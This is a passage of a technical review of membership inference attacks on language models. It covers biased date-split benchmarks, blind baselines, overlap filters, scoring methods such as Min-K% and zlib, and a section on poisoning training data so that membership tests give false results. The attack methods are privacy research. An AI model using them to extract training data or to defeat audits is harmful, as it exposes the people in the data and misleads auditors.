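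The review gives much weaker support to the claim that realistic models are safe. Only seven combinations have a competitive target that is not overfitted. All seven use handwritten digits, a table of census data or a data set on cancer cells, and none involves LiRA or RMIA, a newer attack that needs fewer reference models. The literature has hardly tested strong attacks on good classifiers, so the review does not show that such attacks fail.

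The cost condition is also questionable. One attack on the handwritten digits meets the other three conditions, although it found only one member. It fails on cost because it needs 50 extra models, and any attack that needs two or more counts as expensive, however small the models are. Yet training 50 classifiers for handwritten digits takes little compute. Attackers can also reuse reference models for many records, and developers who audit their own models may be able to train far more reference models than outside attackers can.

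### Whether harm requires certainty

The framework's most ambitious requirement is that the data cover an entire population. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker who finds a record matching what she knows about Bob cannot be sure that it is his, because other people may share those details. She could rule that out only if the data covered everyone, but then she would already know that Bob's record was included, and the attack would be pointless. They call this the membership paradox.

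The paradox depends on which population the data cover. A national register of dementia patients may include every such patient, yet an outsider does not know who is on it, so learning that someone is on it reveals their diagnosis for certain. The attacker can also identify Bob without data on the whole population. The EDPB notes in its draft guidelines that a record is more likely to be unique the more details it contains. Few people share a long medical history.

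Harm may not require certainty. Suppose that 1% of the applicants to an insurer are in the training data of a model for addiction patients, and the insurer runs an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%. About half of the applicants it flags are patients. This is far below the 95% threshold, but an insurer whose suspicion rises from 1% to 50% can turn someone down without proving anything. The other half are also harmed, because the insurer wrongly treats them as addiction patients. Jebreel and colleagues write that an effective attack should significantly shift the attacker's prior belief, which is a much weaker requirement than certainty, and they concede that less reliable inferences could provide leads for further investigation.

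The law does not support the opposite extreme either. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB asks whether a technique is precise and reliable enough for someone to tell a person apart and treat them differently, and a very noisy attack does not meet that test. A 95% threshold makes sense for a public accusation but is too strict as a general test of harm.

Jebreel and colleagues advise developers not to use differential privacy or similar protections unless the data meet the conditions under which disclosure is certain. They point out that in healthcare even a 1% loss of performance can have serious consequences. When those conditions hold, they recommend measures aimed at the data, such as training on a sample of the population or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. They also suggest that regulators consider relaxing their requirements.

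This advice covers classifiers and other predictive models, not generative ones. Jebreel and colleagues leave language models to future work, noting that these models can memorize and leak training data and that it is less clear how to check conditions on data from more than one data set. The difference matters because an attacker normally needs to have a record already to run a membership attack on a classifier, whereas a language model may output a record the attacker has never seen.

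### Where the views depend on facts

Some of the disagreement is about standards, such as how likely a disclosure must be before it counts and who must prove it. The rest is about facts that experiments can establish, including whether the test sets are fair. The differential privacy inequality compares models trained with and without the same record. If the members and non-members differ in date or style, the ratio of TPR to FPR neither sets a lower limit on ε nor measures a threat to anyone.

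The strength of the attack matters just as much. Jebreel and colleagues report that LiRA falls to near-random guessing when the attacker has only two reference models, so the same target can look private or leaky depending on how many the tester uses. If an attack on a language model with billions of parameters does no better than chance, the model may retain little about most documents, or the tester may have lacked the resources for a strong attack. The claim that the attacks do not work needs evidence that strong ones also become less effective as models and data grow.

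The answer can also depend on the unit of inference. Differential privacy protects whatever the developer counts as one record, and the protection weakens for anyone with several records. If each page has a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0, an author with 100 pages in the data is guaranteed only ε = 100, which is worthless. An attacker might learn almost nothing from any one page but a good deal from the whole book. The false-positive argument of Zhang and colleagues applies to books as much as to pages, because more text may strengthen the signal, but the tester still lacks a model trained without the book.

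Repeatability matters mainly for claims about individuals. One attack in the review by Jebreel and colleagues identified an average of 2.8 members of CIFAR-10 with perfect precision, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The review also cites work by Ye and colleagues in which the same record was classified as a member for one model but not for another trained slightly differently. Different attacks on the same model can also identify different members. This variation isn't a problem for differential privacy, because its probabilities are already taken over the randomness of training. But a single run is a poor guide for a person who wants to know whether her own record is at risk.

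The last open question is whether membership scores track other kinds of leakage. Auditors can plant their own records to measure what a model retains, but a developer usually wants to know which real records a user could extract. If the records with the highest membership scores are also the easiest to extract, a membership test can replace a search that takes more compute. Otherwise, a developer who removes the highest-scoring records may leave the extractable ones in place.

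## Whether members and non-members are comparable

An experiment can answer these questions only if the members and non-members in its test set differ in nothing except whether the model trained on them. Post-hoc splits often don't meet this condition. The most obvious case is when the non-members were written after the developer stopped collecting data, because the two groups then also differ in date.

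### Splits by date

Weijia Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, the best-known test set of this kind, in 2023. Its members come from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and its non-members from event pages from after January 1, 2023, so it can be used for any model trained between those dates. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) gives as examples a member about the European Aquatics Championships of August 2014 and a non-member about the Academy Awards ceremony of March 12, 2023.

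These members and non-members can be told apart without a language model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) guessed that a text was a member if the latest date in it fell before 2023. This rule identified 52.3% of the members at an FPR of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which does query the model. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, on 80% of the test set, and it identified 94.7% of the members in the rest.

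Splitting members from non-members by date helps an attack even if the attack does not use dates. A model trained in 2020 was trained on many pages about the events of 2014 and none about the events of 2023. It will predict the names and phrases in an older article better, and so have a lower loss on it, even if that article was never in its training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured this effect on a version of Pythia with 12 billion parameters. On Wikipedia articles, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.516 when the non-members came from the same period as the members, and 0.680 when they came from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of an attack that subtracts the loss under a second language model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

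Das and colleagues repeated their exercise on seven more test sets. RedPajama and the Pile are public collections of training text, and LAION is a public collection of images with captions.

| Test set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events before 2017 | Events after January 1, 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
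| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 memorized | Books first published in or after 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Pile articles from before March 2020 | Articles created after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Pile papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers in RedPajama | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
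| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English captions in LAION | Foreign captions, machine-translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books put online before February 2019 | Books put online later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind baseline scores higher in every row, although three of the margins are less than one percentage point and could be noise. The blind scores matter more than the margins, because on a sound test set a blind baseline has an AUC of about 0.5, or a TPR equal to its FPR. Only the month-against-month comparison comes near that.

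Despite these results, the published attacks may still learn something from the model. The bag-of-words classifier learned from labeled examples in the test set, which the simple loss attack does not need. On BookMIA, Das and colleagues also tried splitting the data by author, so that no author's books appeared in both the classifier's training and test data and it could not use the names of recurring characters. Its AUC dropped to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880. GPT-3 may well have leaked something about those books, but a test set like this cannot show how much of the 0.880 comes from the model.

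### Attempts to repair the split

Several of these test sets come from researchers who knew about the problem and tried to remove it. The Gutenberg set, for example, contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, for both members and non-members. But Project Gutenberg had changed the notice at the front of each book, and links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, without the notices, and still identified 16.6% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%.

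The non-members in LAION-MI are foreign captions translated into English and selected so that a classifier could not easily tell them from the members. The two groups were hard to separate on average, but some members still stood out because their captions contained Cyrillic letters or a special kind of space that the translation program never or almost never produced.

The month-against-month comparison leaves the least room for differences, but research topics still changed between the two months. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and a large computer vision conference had its deadline on March 8. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a word from that conference's template.

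### The literature that relied on these sets

At almost the same time, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, asked how much of the field depended on such data. They tabulated 22 studies of attacks on language models from 2019 to 2024 by target, unit of text, motive and test data. The earlier studies mostly concerned fine-tuned models and privacy. The later ones mostly concerned pre-training data, were motivated by copyright or test contamination, and usually relied on post-hoc splits. Ten of the 22 used WikiMIA or a custom set from the same source. They counted at least ten new attacks evaluated on post-hoc data.

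They then ran their own blind baseline on six of the post-hoc sets. It was a random forest of 500 very shallow decision trees whose only inputs were the counts of words that appear in at least 5% of the documents. They trained it on 80% of each set, tested it on the rest, and noted which words it relied on.

| Test set | AUC from words alone | Some of the most telling words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, excerpts of 128 tokens | 0.994 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
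| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg, full books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, http |
| The same books without their first and last tenth | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
| arXiv papers | 0.690 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts only) | 0.596 | training, github |
| StackMIA (questions and answers from Stack Exchange) | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |

The scores for abstracts and Stack Exchange are modest, so the shift there may be small. But this classifier is very crude, and its AUC is only a lower bound on how well membership can be predicted from the text. Even a score near 0.5 would not prove that two groups are alike.

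Meeus and colleagues also ran eleven published attacks against a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on a much cleaner split, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.54. Some of those attacks were known for outperforming earlier ones on WikiMIA, so both the claim that large models leak a lot and the ranking of the attacks had been based on faulty data.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares its new benchmark with eight earlier ones, four of which still split members from non-members by date. One of the four, a 2025 version of WikiMIA, keeps the members from before 2017 and moves the non-members to after 2024, which widens the gap in time between the two groups.

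### Cleaning only one side

The cleaner split in that experiment comes from the Pile, the collection EleutherAI trained Pythia on. Its makers set aside a random test set before any training. Meeus and colleagues' blind baseline had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of the Pile, about what one would expect from a random split.

A random split has a different problem, because much of the held-out text also occurs in the training data. Duan and colleagues measured this overlap by computing the share of each test text's 7-grams (sequences of seven words) that occur somewhere in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central and 76.9% for code from GitHub. Web pages repeat text from other pages, and programmers copy files. A non-member whose 7-grams are mostly in the training data will be hard for any attack to distinguish from a member.

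The obvious remedy is to discard non-members that overlap too much with the training data. Duan and colleagues did this for MIMIR, their public benchmark, in two versions. The lenient version discards a non-member if over 80% of its 13-grams occur in the training data, and the strict version discards it if over 20% of its 7-grams do. The problem is that the filter applies only to non-members.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 members and 400 of 1,000 non-members consist largely of stock text, such as software licenses. The filter removes the 400 non-members but leaves the 400 members. Guessing "member" for every document that is largely stock text then identifies 40% of the members with no false positives, without using the model.

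The AUCs below come from two sets of experiments. The attack columns give the best result from the five attacks that Duan and colleagues ran on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, and the blind columns give the results of Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier.

| Part of the Pile | Blind, random split | Blind, strict filter | Best attack, before strict filter | Best attack, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
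| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| General web pages | 0.551 | 0.539 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.730 | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.783 | 0.559 | 0.792 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.860 | 0.690 | 0.908 |

Where the strict filter makes the attacks look strong, it also lets a classifier that has never seen the model succeed. The exception is general web pages, where this blind classifier's score does not change but the best attack still gains 0.06. The filter may have removed real duplicates that were hiding a signal, or it may have kept unusual pages that are hard for a model to predict for reasons that word counts don't capture. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

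Duan and colleagues did not recommend the strict filter, and they warned that it makes the test differ from the standard membership game. With the lenient filter, the blind baseline scores near chance on every part of the data except GitHub, where it scores 0.679. Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend the lenient filter with the GitHub part removed.

Wang and colleagues point out that no filter of this type is completely sound, however lenient. If a rare document exists in two copies and both are in the training data, deduplication leaves one. If both are in the test set, both survive, because the filter compares test documents only with training documents. To avoid this, the developer would have to deduplicate the whole corpus before splitting it, which is impossible for a model that already exists. The version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data has a similar flaw, because EleutherAI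 deduplicated the training set but not the test set.

### A prize-winning attack on a second test

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) won a best paper award at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. A model gives common words a high probability whether or not it has seen the text, so the paper's attack scores a text by the divergence between the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens and the frequencies of those tokens in a large reference corpus. The paper also introduced PatentMIA, a test set of Chinese patents that again separates members from non-members by date.

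In the first of two checks, Maini and Suri (2024), in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, ran the attack on Wikipedia articles from the Pile's random split, where an article's date does not reveal whether it is a member. The AUC was 0.542 for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, 0.492 for a small GPT-Neo model and 0.600 for GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. The attack had reached 0.7 and more on its original test sets. The plain loss attack reached 0.526 on the Pythia model, so the new score added little.

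They also compared recent articles from WikiMIA with articles from the Pile's held-out data. None of the models had trained on either group, so a score that measures membership should give an AUC of 0.5. The attack gave between 0.637 and 0.689, and the loss attack between 0.636 and 0.671. Both scores therefore reflected some other difference between the groups, most likely the age of the articles. An auditor who set the threshold with recent articles would accuse the developer of training on older articles that it had not used.

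Maini and Suri did not rerun the attack on PatentMIA, so their criticism of that test set is based on its design and on what happened with Wikipedia. The 0.600 result for the largest model also suggests that the attack detects a little real signal. Still, the reported advantage over simpler methods nearly disappears once the dates match, and the flaw in WikiMIA was already public when the paper won its award.

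### What counts as a member

Even with a perfectly random split, which texts count as members depends on the rule for membership. Under the usual rule, a text is a member only if it appears word for word in the training data. Duan and colleagues tested this rule by replacing a few tokens in member texts and treating the results as non-members, which is correct under the rule. They set the threshold so that an attack would flag a known share of true non-members.

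The attacks almost never flagged a copy of a training document that contained random words, even when only one token had changed, because a word that makes no sense in its place raises the loss. They flagged copies slightly more often when 5% of the tokens had been replaced with words of similar meaning. At a threshold that flags 10% of true non-members, the attacks flagged between 2.3% and 8.2% of these copies, so they flagged near-copies of training documents less often than texts from outside the training data.

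Whether an attack is wrong to flag a non-member that overlaps with the training data depends on what the tester wants to know. If a confidential memo says "Product launch in Q2, 2025", a model that has learned the launch date has leaked it, and an attack that labels every paraphrase a non-member will miss the leak. For a novel, however, flagging overlap could mislead the publisher, because the model may know the famous lines only from quotations. Meeus and colleagues leave open whether a benchmark should contain such overlap. Removing it makes the test cleaner but less like the cases that people go to court about.

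*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) examines the wider rule, which also counts a text as a member if something close enough to it was in the training data. The paper tries four definitions of closeness: being identical, sharing a 7-gram, having a small edit distance, and having similar vectors from an embedding model, which represents texts by meaning.

They then show that, under each of these rules, someone who can plant text in the training data can make members and non-members look like each other. The attack exploits the difference between which texts a rule counts as close to the target and which texts affect what the model learns about it. To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a close neighbor of the target and swaps tokens until the rule no longer counts it as close, while keeping the model's internal activations similar. The model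 learns almost as much about the target from the altered text as it would have from the neighbor. To hide a member, the attacker starts with an unrelated text and changes it just enough for the rule to count it as close, for instance by including one 7-gram from the target. The target then counts as a member, although the model has learned almost nothing about it.

Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that a more accurate test is more vulnerable to poisoning. Let m be the target's average score when the training data contain a neighbor, and n its average score when they do not. The test's advantage, summed over all thresholds, equals m − n. A perfect poisoner swaps these averages, so the advantage becomes n − m, the negative of its value on honest data. With an imperfect poisoner, the advantages on honest and poisoned data add up to at most the poisoner's error.

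The experiments used Pythia models fine-tuned for one pass on 100,000 background texts, mixed with 500 texts whose membership was tested. There was one planted text for each member and ten for each non-member. Under the 7-gram rule, the AUC fell from 0.587 to 0.252 for the loss attack and from 0.647 to 0.089 for an attack with a reference model. Under the word-for-word rule, the AUC of the loss attack fell from 0.548 to 0.043. A test on whole collections also failed, as its p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.999 for the members and fell from 0.952 to below 0.001 for the non-members.

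These experiments cover only fine-tuning, where ten planted texts among 100,000 documents have far more weight than they would among the billions in a pre-training corpus. The attacks were weak even before the word-for-word rule was applied, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65. Their collapse under that rule can also be interpreted more favorably. If the training data contain ten slightly altered versions of a text, a test that labels the text a member has correctly detected that the model learned it, and the rule is odd in counting it as a non-member.

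The result is more troubling for disputes than for research. An author who wants to sue could post altered passages of her book online, wait for a developer to collect them, and then present a positive test. A developer could cite the same possibility to dismiss a genuine positive test. Researchers who control the training data in a laboratory do not have to worry about either.

### Designs that make the groups comparable

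The sound designs all select members at random. The simplest is the random hold-out. For this, Das and colleagues recommend DataComp-LM, a benchmark for building training sets, as well as the Pile. The makers of DataComp-LM drew smaller pools at random from 240 trillion tokens of web text and trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. They filtered each pool before training, so a tester has to apply the same filter to the text outside the pool.

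A tester can also use a model from partway through its training. If the developer shuffled the data, the documents the model has already seen come from the same distribution as those it has not yet seen. Wang and colleagues built CheckMIABench this way, and four kinds of blind baseline got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on its Pythia split. The design works only during the first pass over the data, because after that the model has seen every document.

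Researchers can make members and non-members comparable by choosing at random which texts to insert into the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with book passages, biographies and test questions, training open models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and the texts with zero copies serve as non-members. Beforehand, they removed 7,540 training documents that matched one of the inserted texts, since extra copies would have made the counts wrong. For each model, they also trained a matching one without the insertions.

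Meeus and colleagues recommend the bilingual model CroissantLLM, whose training data contain random artificial sequences repeated up to 1,000 times. The generator that made them can produce any number of new sequences to serve as non-members. Because these sequences are stranger than normal text, tests on them measure something closer to the worst case than to the risk for an ordinary web page.

Random assignment makes members and non-members alike on average, but in any one draw the members may still be somewhat easier texts. Matched pairs reduce this noise. In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues paired documents of the same kind that had similar length and similar difficulty for the model before the training stage began, then flipped a coin to choose the member of each pair. They also searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for the candidates and replaced 156 that shared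 a passage of 40 words or more with it. This search could have missed shorter overlaps and paraphrases.

Most commercial models allow none of this. For these models, Meeus and colleagues suggest the month-against-month comparison, which they borrow from economics. Their blind baseline got an AUC of 0.534 on such a split for OpenLLaMA, an open model trained on RedPajama, and Das and colleagues found traces of a shift in the same two months. Shi, Xiang and colleagues instead choose members that match their filtered non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in quality and date, which lowers a blind baseline's AUC to 0.50. Such matching removes only the differences that the tester thought to measure. A random draw also removes the others, so the table contains only designs that use one.

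| Design | What it needs | Open models that allow it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out before training | A random test set from the same corpus; any deduplication or filtering applied equally to both sides | Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX (the Pile); DataComp-LM models up to 6.9 billion parameters | Non-members often share text with members |
| Split at a training checkpoint | Public data, saved checkpoints and the exact, shuffled training order | Pythia, OLMo | Works only within the first pass |
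| Coin-flip insertion | Control of a training run, or a developer who releases one with insertions; removal of stray copies | Hubble (1 and 8 billion parameters); CroissantLLM (1.3 billion) | Inserted texts may be unlike ordinary training data |
| Matched pairs with a coin flip | All that insertion needs, plus a model from before the insertions to measure difficulty | OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters | Expensive; covers one stage of training |
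| Random split for fine-tuning | Model weights and a modest amount of computing | Any model with public weights | Results may not apply to pre-training |

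## Attacks without reference models on billion-parameter language models

Few outsiders can train reference models with billions of parameters. Much of the research on language models therefore relies on reference-free scores, which need only the probabilities that the target gives to the tokens of a text. The main difficulty is that a text may have a low loss either because the model trained on it or because it is easy for any model to predict, as with a list of the days of the week.

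### How the scores work

Let pᵢ be the probability that the target model gives to token i of a text x, given the tokens before it. The loss attack averages −log pᵢ over all n tokens and does not correct for how hard the text is to predict. Each of the other scores adds a correction for this difficulty.

The zlib attack divides the loss by the number of bytes that the text takes up after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

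zlib(x) = loss(x) / bytes(x)

One attack scores a text by dividing its average loss per token by its total compressed size in bytes, and a low score suggests a member. Repetitive text has a low loss under any model, but it also compresses to few bytes, so the division raises its score. Because the loss is an average and the size is a total, a long text scores lower than a short one with the same loss. Testers therefore have to match the lengths of members and non-members.

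Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed together with WikiMIA, averages over only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If M is the set of those tokens,

Min-K%(x) = −(1/|M|) × Σ_{i in M} log pᵢ.

The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities most. Take the sentence "The museum opens at noon", with invented probabilities:

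| Token | Probability if the model never trained on the sentence | Probability if it did |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| museum | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| opens | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| noon | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Loss** | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| **Min-K% with k = 40** | 3.80 | 2.76 |

In the middle column, the values of −log pᵢ (with natural logarithms) are 1.61, 4.61, 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average is 2.44. With k = 40, Min-K% uses only the two least likely tokens, "museum" and "noon", and averages their values, 4.61 and 3.00. Training lowers Min-K% by about 1.0 but the loss by only about 0.4, because Min-K% leaves out the three tokens that did not change. However, Min-K% depends on two tokens instead of five, so a single odd word can make a member look like a non-member.

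Min-K%++ also asks how uncertain the model was at each position. It replaces log pᵢ with

zᵢ = (log pᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own prediction at that point. The score is the average of the lowest k% of the zᵢ, and a high value suggests a member. Suppose that "noon" has a probability of 0.05. If the model gives the other 0.95 to "nine", zᵢ is −4.4, which is a bad miss. If the model gives 0.15 to "nine" and 0.05 each to "noon" and 16 other words, zᵢ is −0.4, because the model had no good guess and "noon" did about as well as any.

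The neighborhood attack compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model replaces a few words to make m neighbors x̃₁, …, x̃ₘ, and the score is

neighborhood(x) = loss(x) − (1/m) × Σ loss(x̃ⱼ).

A strongly negative value means that the model assigns a much higher probability to this exact wording than to near-equivalents, which suggests that the text was in the training data. With 100 neighbors, the attacker must run the target model 101 times per text.

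ReCaLL puts a passage P that the model did not train on in front of the text and measures how much the loss changes:

ReCaLL(x) = loss(x | P) / loss(x)

The method assumes that an unrelated passage disturbs the model's prediction of a member more than its prediction of a non-member, so a high ratio suggests a member. The attacker needs at least one text known to be a non-member.

### Pythia on the Pile

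In 2024 Duan and colleagues ran the loss, zlib, Min-K% and neighborhood attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with an attack that uses a reference model. Members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its random test set, after the lenient filter for overlap. They used 10,000 of each for the Pile as a whole and 1,000 of each for seven of its parts, and cut every text to at most 200 words. These are the AUCs for the whole Pile:

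| Parameters | Loss | Zlib | Min-K% | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.503 | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.499 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.506 |
| 12 billion | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.511 |

With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.004, so the 0.521 is unlikely to be due to chance. But an AUC that low is almost useless to an attacker, and some of the excess over 0.5 may come from the filter. These attacks did well only on the GitHub part of the Pile, where a blind classifier also does well. On the other six parts, no reference-free attack had an AUC above 0.533.

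Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a single pass over a huge corpus leaves little imprint of any one text. To test the effect of corpus size, they attacked checkpoints that EleutherAI had saved during training, each time using members from the latest 100 training steps. The attacks did no better than chance at the start, improved quickly over the next few thousand steps, and then slowly got worse as the models trained on more data. Attacks on the 2.8-billion-parameter model were an exception and stayed near chance throughout.

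To test the effect of repetition, they attacked a family of 2.8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 55 billion tokens in total, with the number of passes over the data ranging from one to 14. Attack performance rose steadily with the number of passes. Because the total was fixed, models with more passes were also trained on fewer distinct texts, so the experiment supports repetition as an explanation but does not separate its effect from that of corpus size.

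The other explanation is that members and non-members share so much text that the distinction between them is blurred. The evidence for this is the rise in AUC under the strict filter, which is weaker evidence because the filter also improves a blind classifier.

They also tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using held-out text from the same sources, and found AUCs near 0.5. Some were lower, such as 0.463 for the loss attack on Reddit posts. An AUC clearly below 0.5 means members tended to have higher loss, which is hard to attribute to training and more likely reflects a small difference between the member and non-member texts.

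### A split inside the training run

For CheckMIABench, Wang and colleagues used Pythia's training order to avoid most of these problems. They took the step-97,000 checkpoints of the models trained on the deduplicated Pile, shortly before the first pass over the data ended at about step 98,500. Members came from the data used before step 97,000 and non-members from the data used in the next 1,500 steps.

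They ran six attacks on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attacks were loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++, ReCaLL and MoPe. MoPe needs access to the model's weights, because it adds small random noise to them and measures how the loss responds. All 30 AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. At an FPR of 1%, MoPe identified 2.5% of members for the smallest model, but only 0.6% to 1.5% for the larger ones.

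They repeated the test on OLMo 7B at step 400,000, which is 88% of the way through its first pass over a corpus of two trillion tokens. The blind baselines had AUCs between 0.491 and 0.496.

| Attack on OLMo 7B | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.505 | 1.0% |
| Zlib | 0.499 | 1.9% |
| Min-K% | 0.504 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.490 | 0.9% |
| ReCaLL | 0.521 | 1.1% |

The standard error in both tests is about 0.013, so even an AUC of 0.521 could be due to chance, and the tests cannot rule out an effect as small as the one Duan and colleagues found on the whole Pile. The loss attack's AUC on Pythia was between 0.506 and 0.513 for every model size, which is consistent with either a tiny signal or none.

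Wang and colleagues also drew members from the entire run up to the checkpoint, and the model had trained on most of them tens of thousands of steps earlier. Duan and colleagues found that recently used texts are noticeably easier to detect, so an attack might score above either average on the last documents of a training run.

### OLMo-Detect

Both tests concern pre-training data, mixed together from many sources. In OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues cover every stage of training and report each kind of data separately. Their targets are the finished, instruction-following versions of OLMo 2, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The test data are of nine kinds:

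- from pre-training, web pages, academic papers, mathematical web pages and computer code;
- from mid-training, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with worked solutions;
- from post-training, example conversations, preference pairs and prompts for reinforcement learning.

Non-members come from the parts of the same sources that OLMo 2's developers did not use. Shi and colleagues discarded any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-grams occurred in the training data. In the remaining texts, the average overlap was 5.31%.

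For some sources, the developers had kept only text above a quality threshold, such as code from repositories with at least two GitHub stars. Randomly chosen excluded texts would then be of lower quality than the members, so Shi and colleagues took non-members that had just missed the threshold and members that had just passed it. They then used a computer search to select members whose word frequencies, and dates where available, matched those of the non-members. Both sides also had to have the same number of texts and nearly the same number of tokens, about 217,000 per side for each kind of data.

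Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks, 15 of them unsupervised, meaning the attacker has no labeled examples of members and non-members. Zlib was the best of the 15, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 across all 15. It dates from 2021 and is among the simplest.

| Attack | Average AUC over stages and model sizes |
|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.68 |
| Divergence from word frequencies (the prize-winning attack of 2024) | 0.67 |
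| Min-K% | 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.65 |
| Neighborhood | 0.59 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 |
| Asking the model to pick the original from among paraphrases | 0.49 |
| ReCaLL | 0.46 |

Labeled examples hardly helped. The best supervised attack, a classifier trained on how the loss changes from token to token, also reached an AUC of 0.68 when its labeled examples matched the kind of text under test. The same features without labels gave 0.65. When the labeled examples came from the other eight kinds of data, the AUC fell to 0.61, so the classifier had largely learned what distinguishes members within one kind of data.

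These AUCs are higher than those on CheckMIABench, even for pre-training data, where zlib averaged 0.59. One reason may be that the filter applies only to non-members, which was also the flaw in the strict version of MIMIR. The threshold is again 20%, though for longer sequences. The blind baseline that Shi and colleagues ran stayed at chance, but it uses only word counts, which they had matched, so the members could still contain more stock phrasing than the non-members. The search also matched the average length of the texts but not the spread of lengths, which matters for zlib. Some of the extra 0.09 may still reflect membership, because the filter also removes non-members that contain training text and so hide a signal.

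### Mathematics, repetition and model size

The averages hide large differences between kinds of data. The table gives the average AUC of the eight attacks that reached at least 0.60 overall, and the average number of times a member occurred in the training data.

| Kind of data | Stage | AUC | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K questions after worked examples | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 1.25 |
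| GSM8K | Mid-training | 0.88 | 6.00 |
| Competition-style problems (MATH) after worked examples | Reinforcement learning | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Java code | Pre-training | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Web pages | Pre-training | 0.62 | 9.00 |
| Conversations with chatbots | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.62 | 2.00 |
| Stack Overflow | Mid-training | 0.61 | 6.00 |
| Mathematics on Stack Exchange | Mid-training | 0.61 | 6.00 |
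| Python code | Pre-training | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Multilingual instructions | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 2.09 |
| Mathematical web pages | Pre-training | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Academic papers | Pre-training | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Preference pairs | Preference tuning | 0.50 | 1.13 |

Several of these sets have fewer than 200 texts on each side, so differences of a few hundredths in AUC mean little. The gap between the curated mathematics sets and everything else is far larger, and GSM8K has more than 1,000 questions on each side. For these eight attacks, mid-training data are the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.75, against 0.58 for pre-training and 0.65 for post-training. Without the three curated sets, the AUC is 0.61 for mid-training, 0.57 for pre-training and 0.55 for post-training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the kind of data matters more than the stage. Web pages and forum posts about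 mathematics are no easier to detect than other text, so mathematical content alone does not explain the gap.

They also argue that repetition does not explain the pattern, since web pages occur most often and are hard to detect. The Stack Exchange texts are a better comparison, because they occur as often as the GSM8K questions at the same stage and reach only 0.61. But the count of 1.25 for the top row probably understates the exposure. The attacks target the finished model, which OLMo 2's developers trained on GSM8K's training questions in mid-training and again in reinforcement learning, and the table counts the two uses separately.

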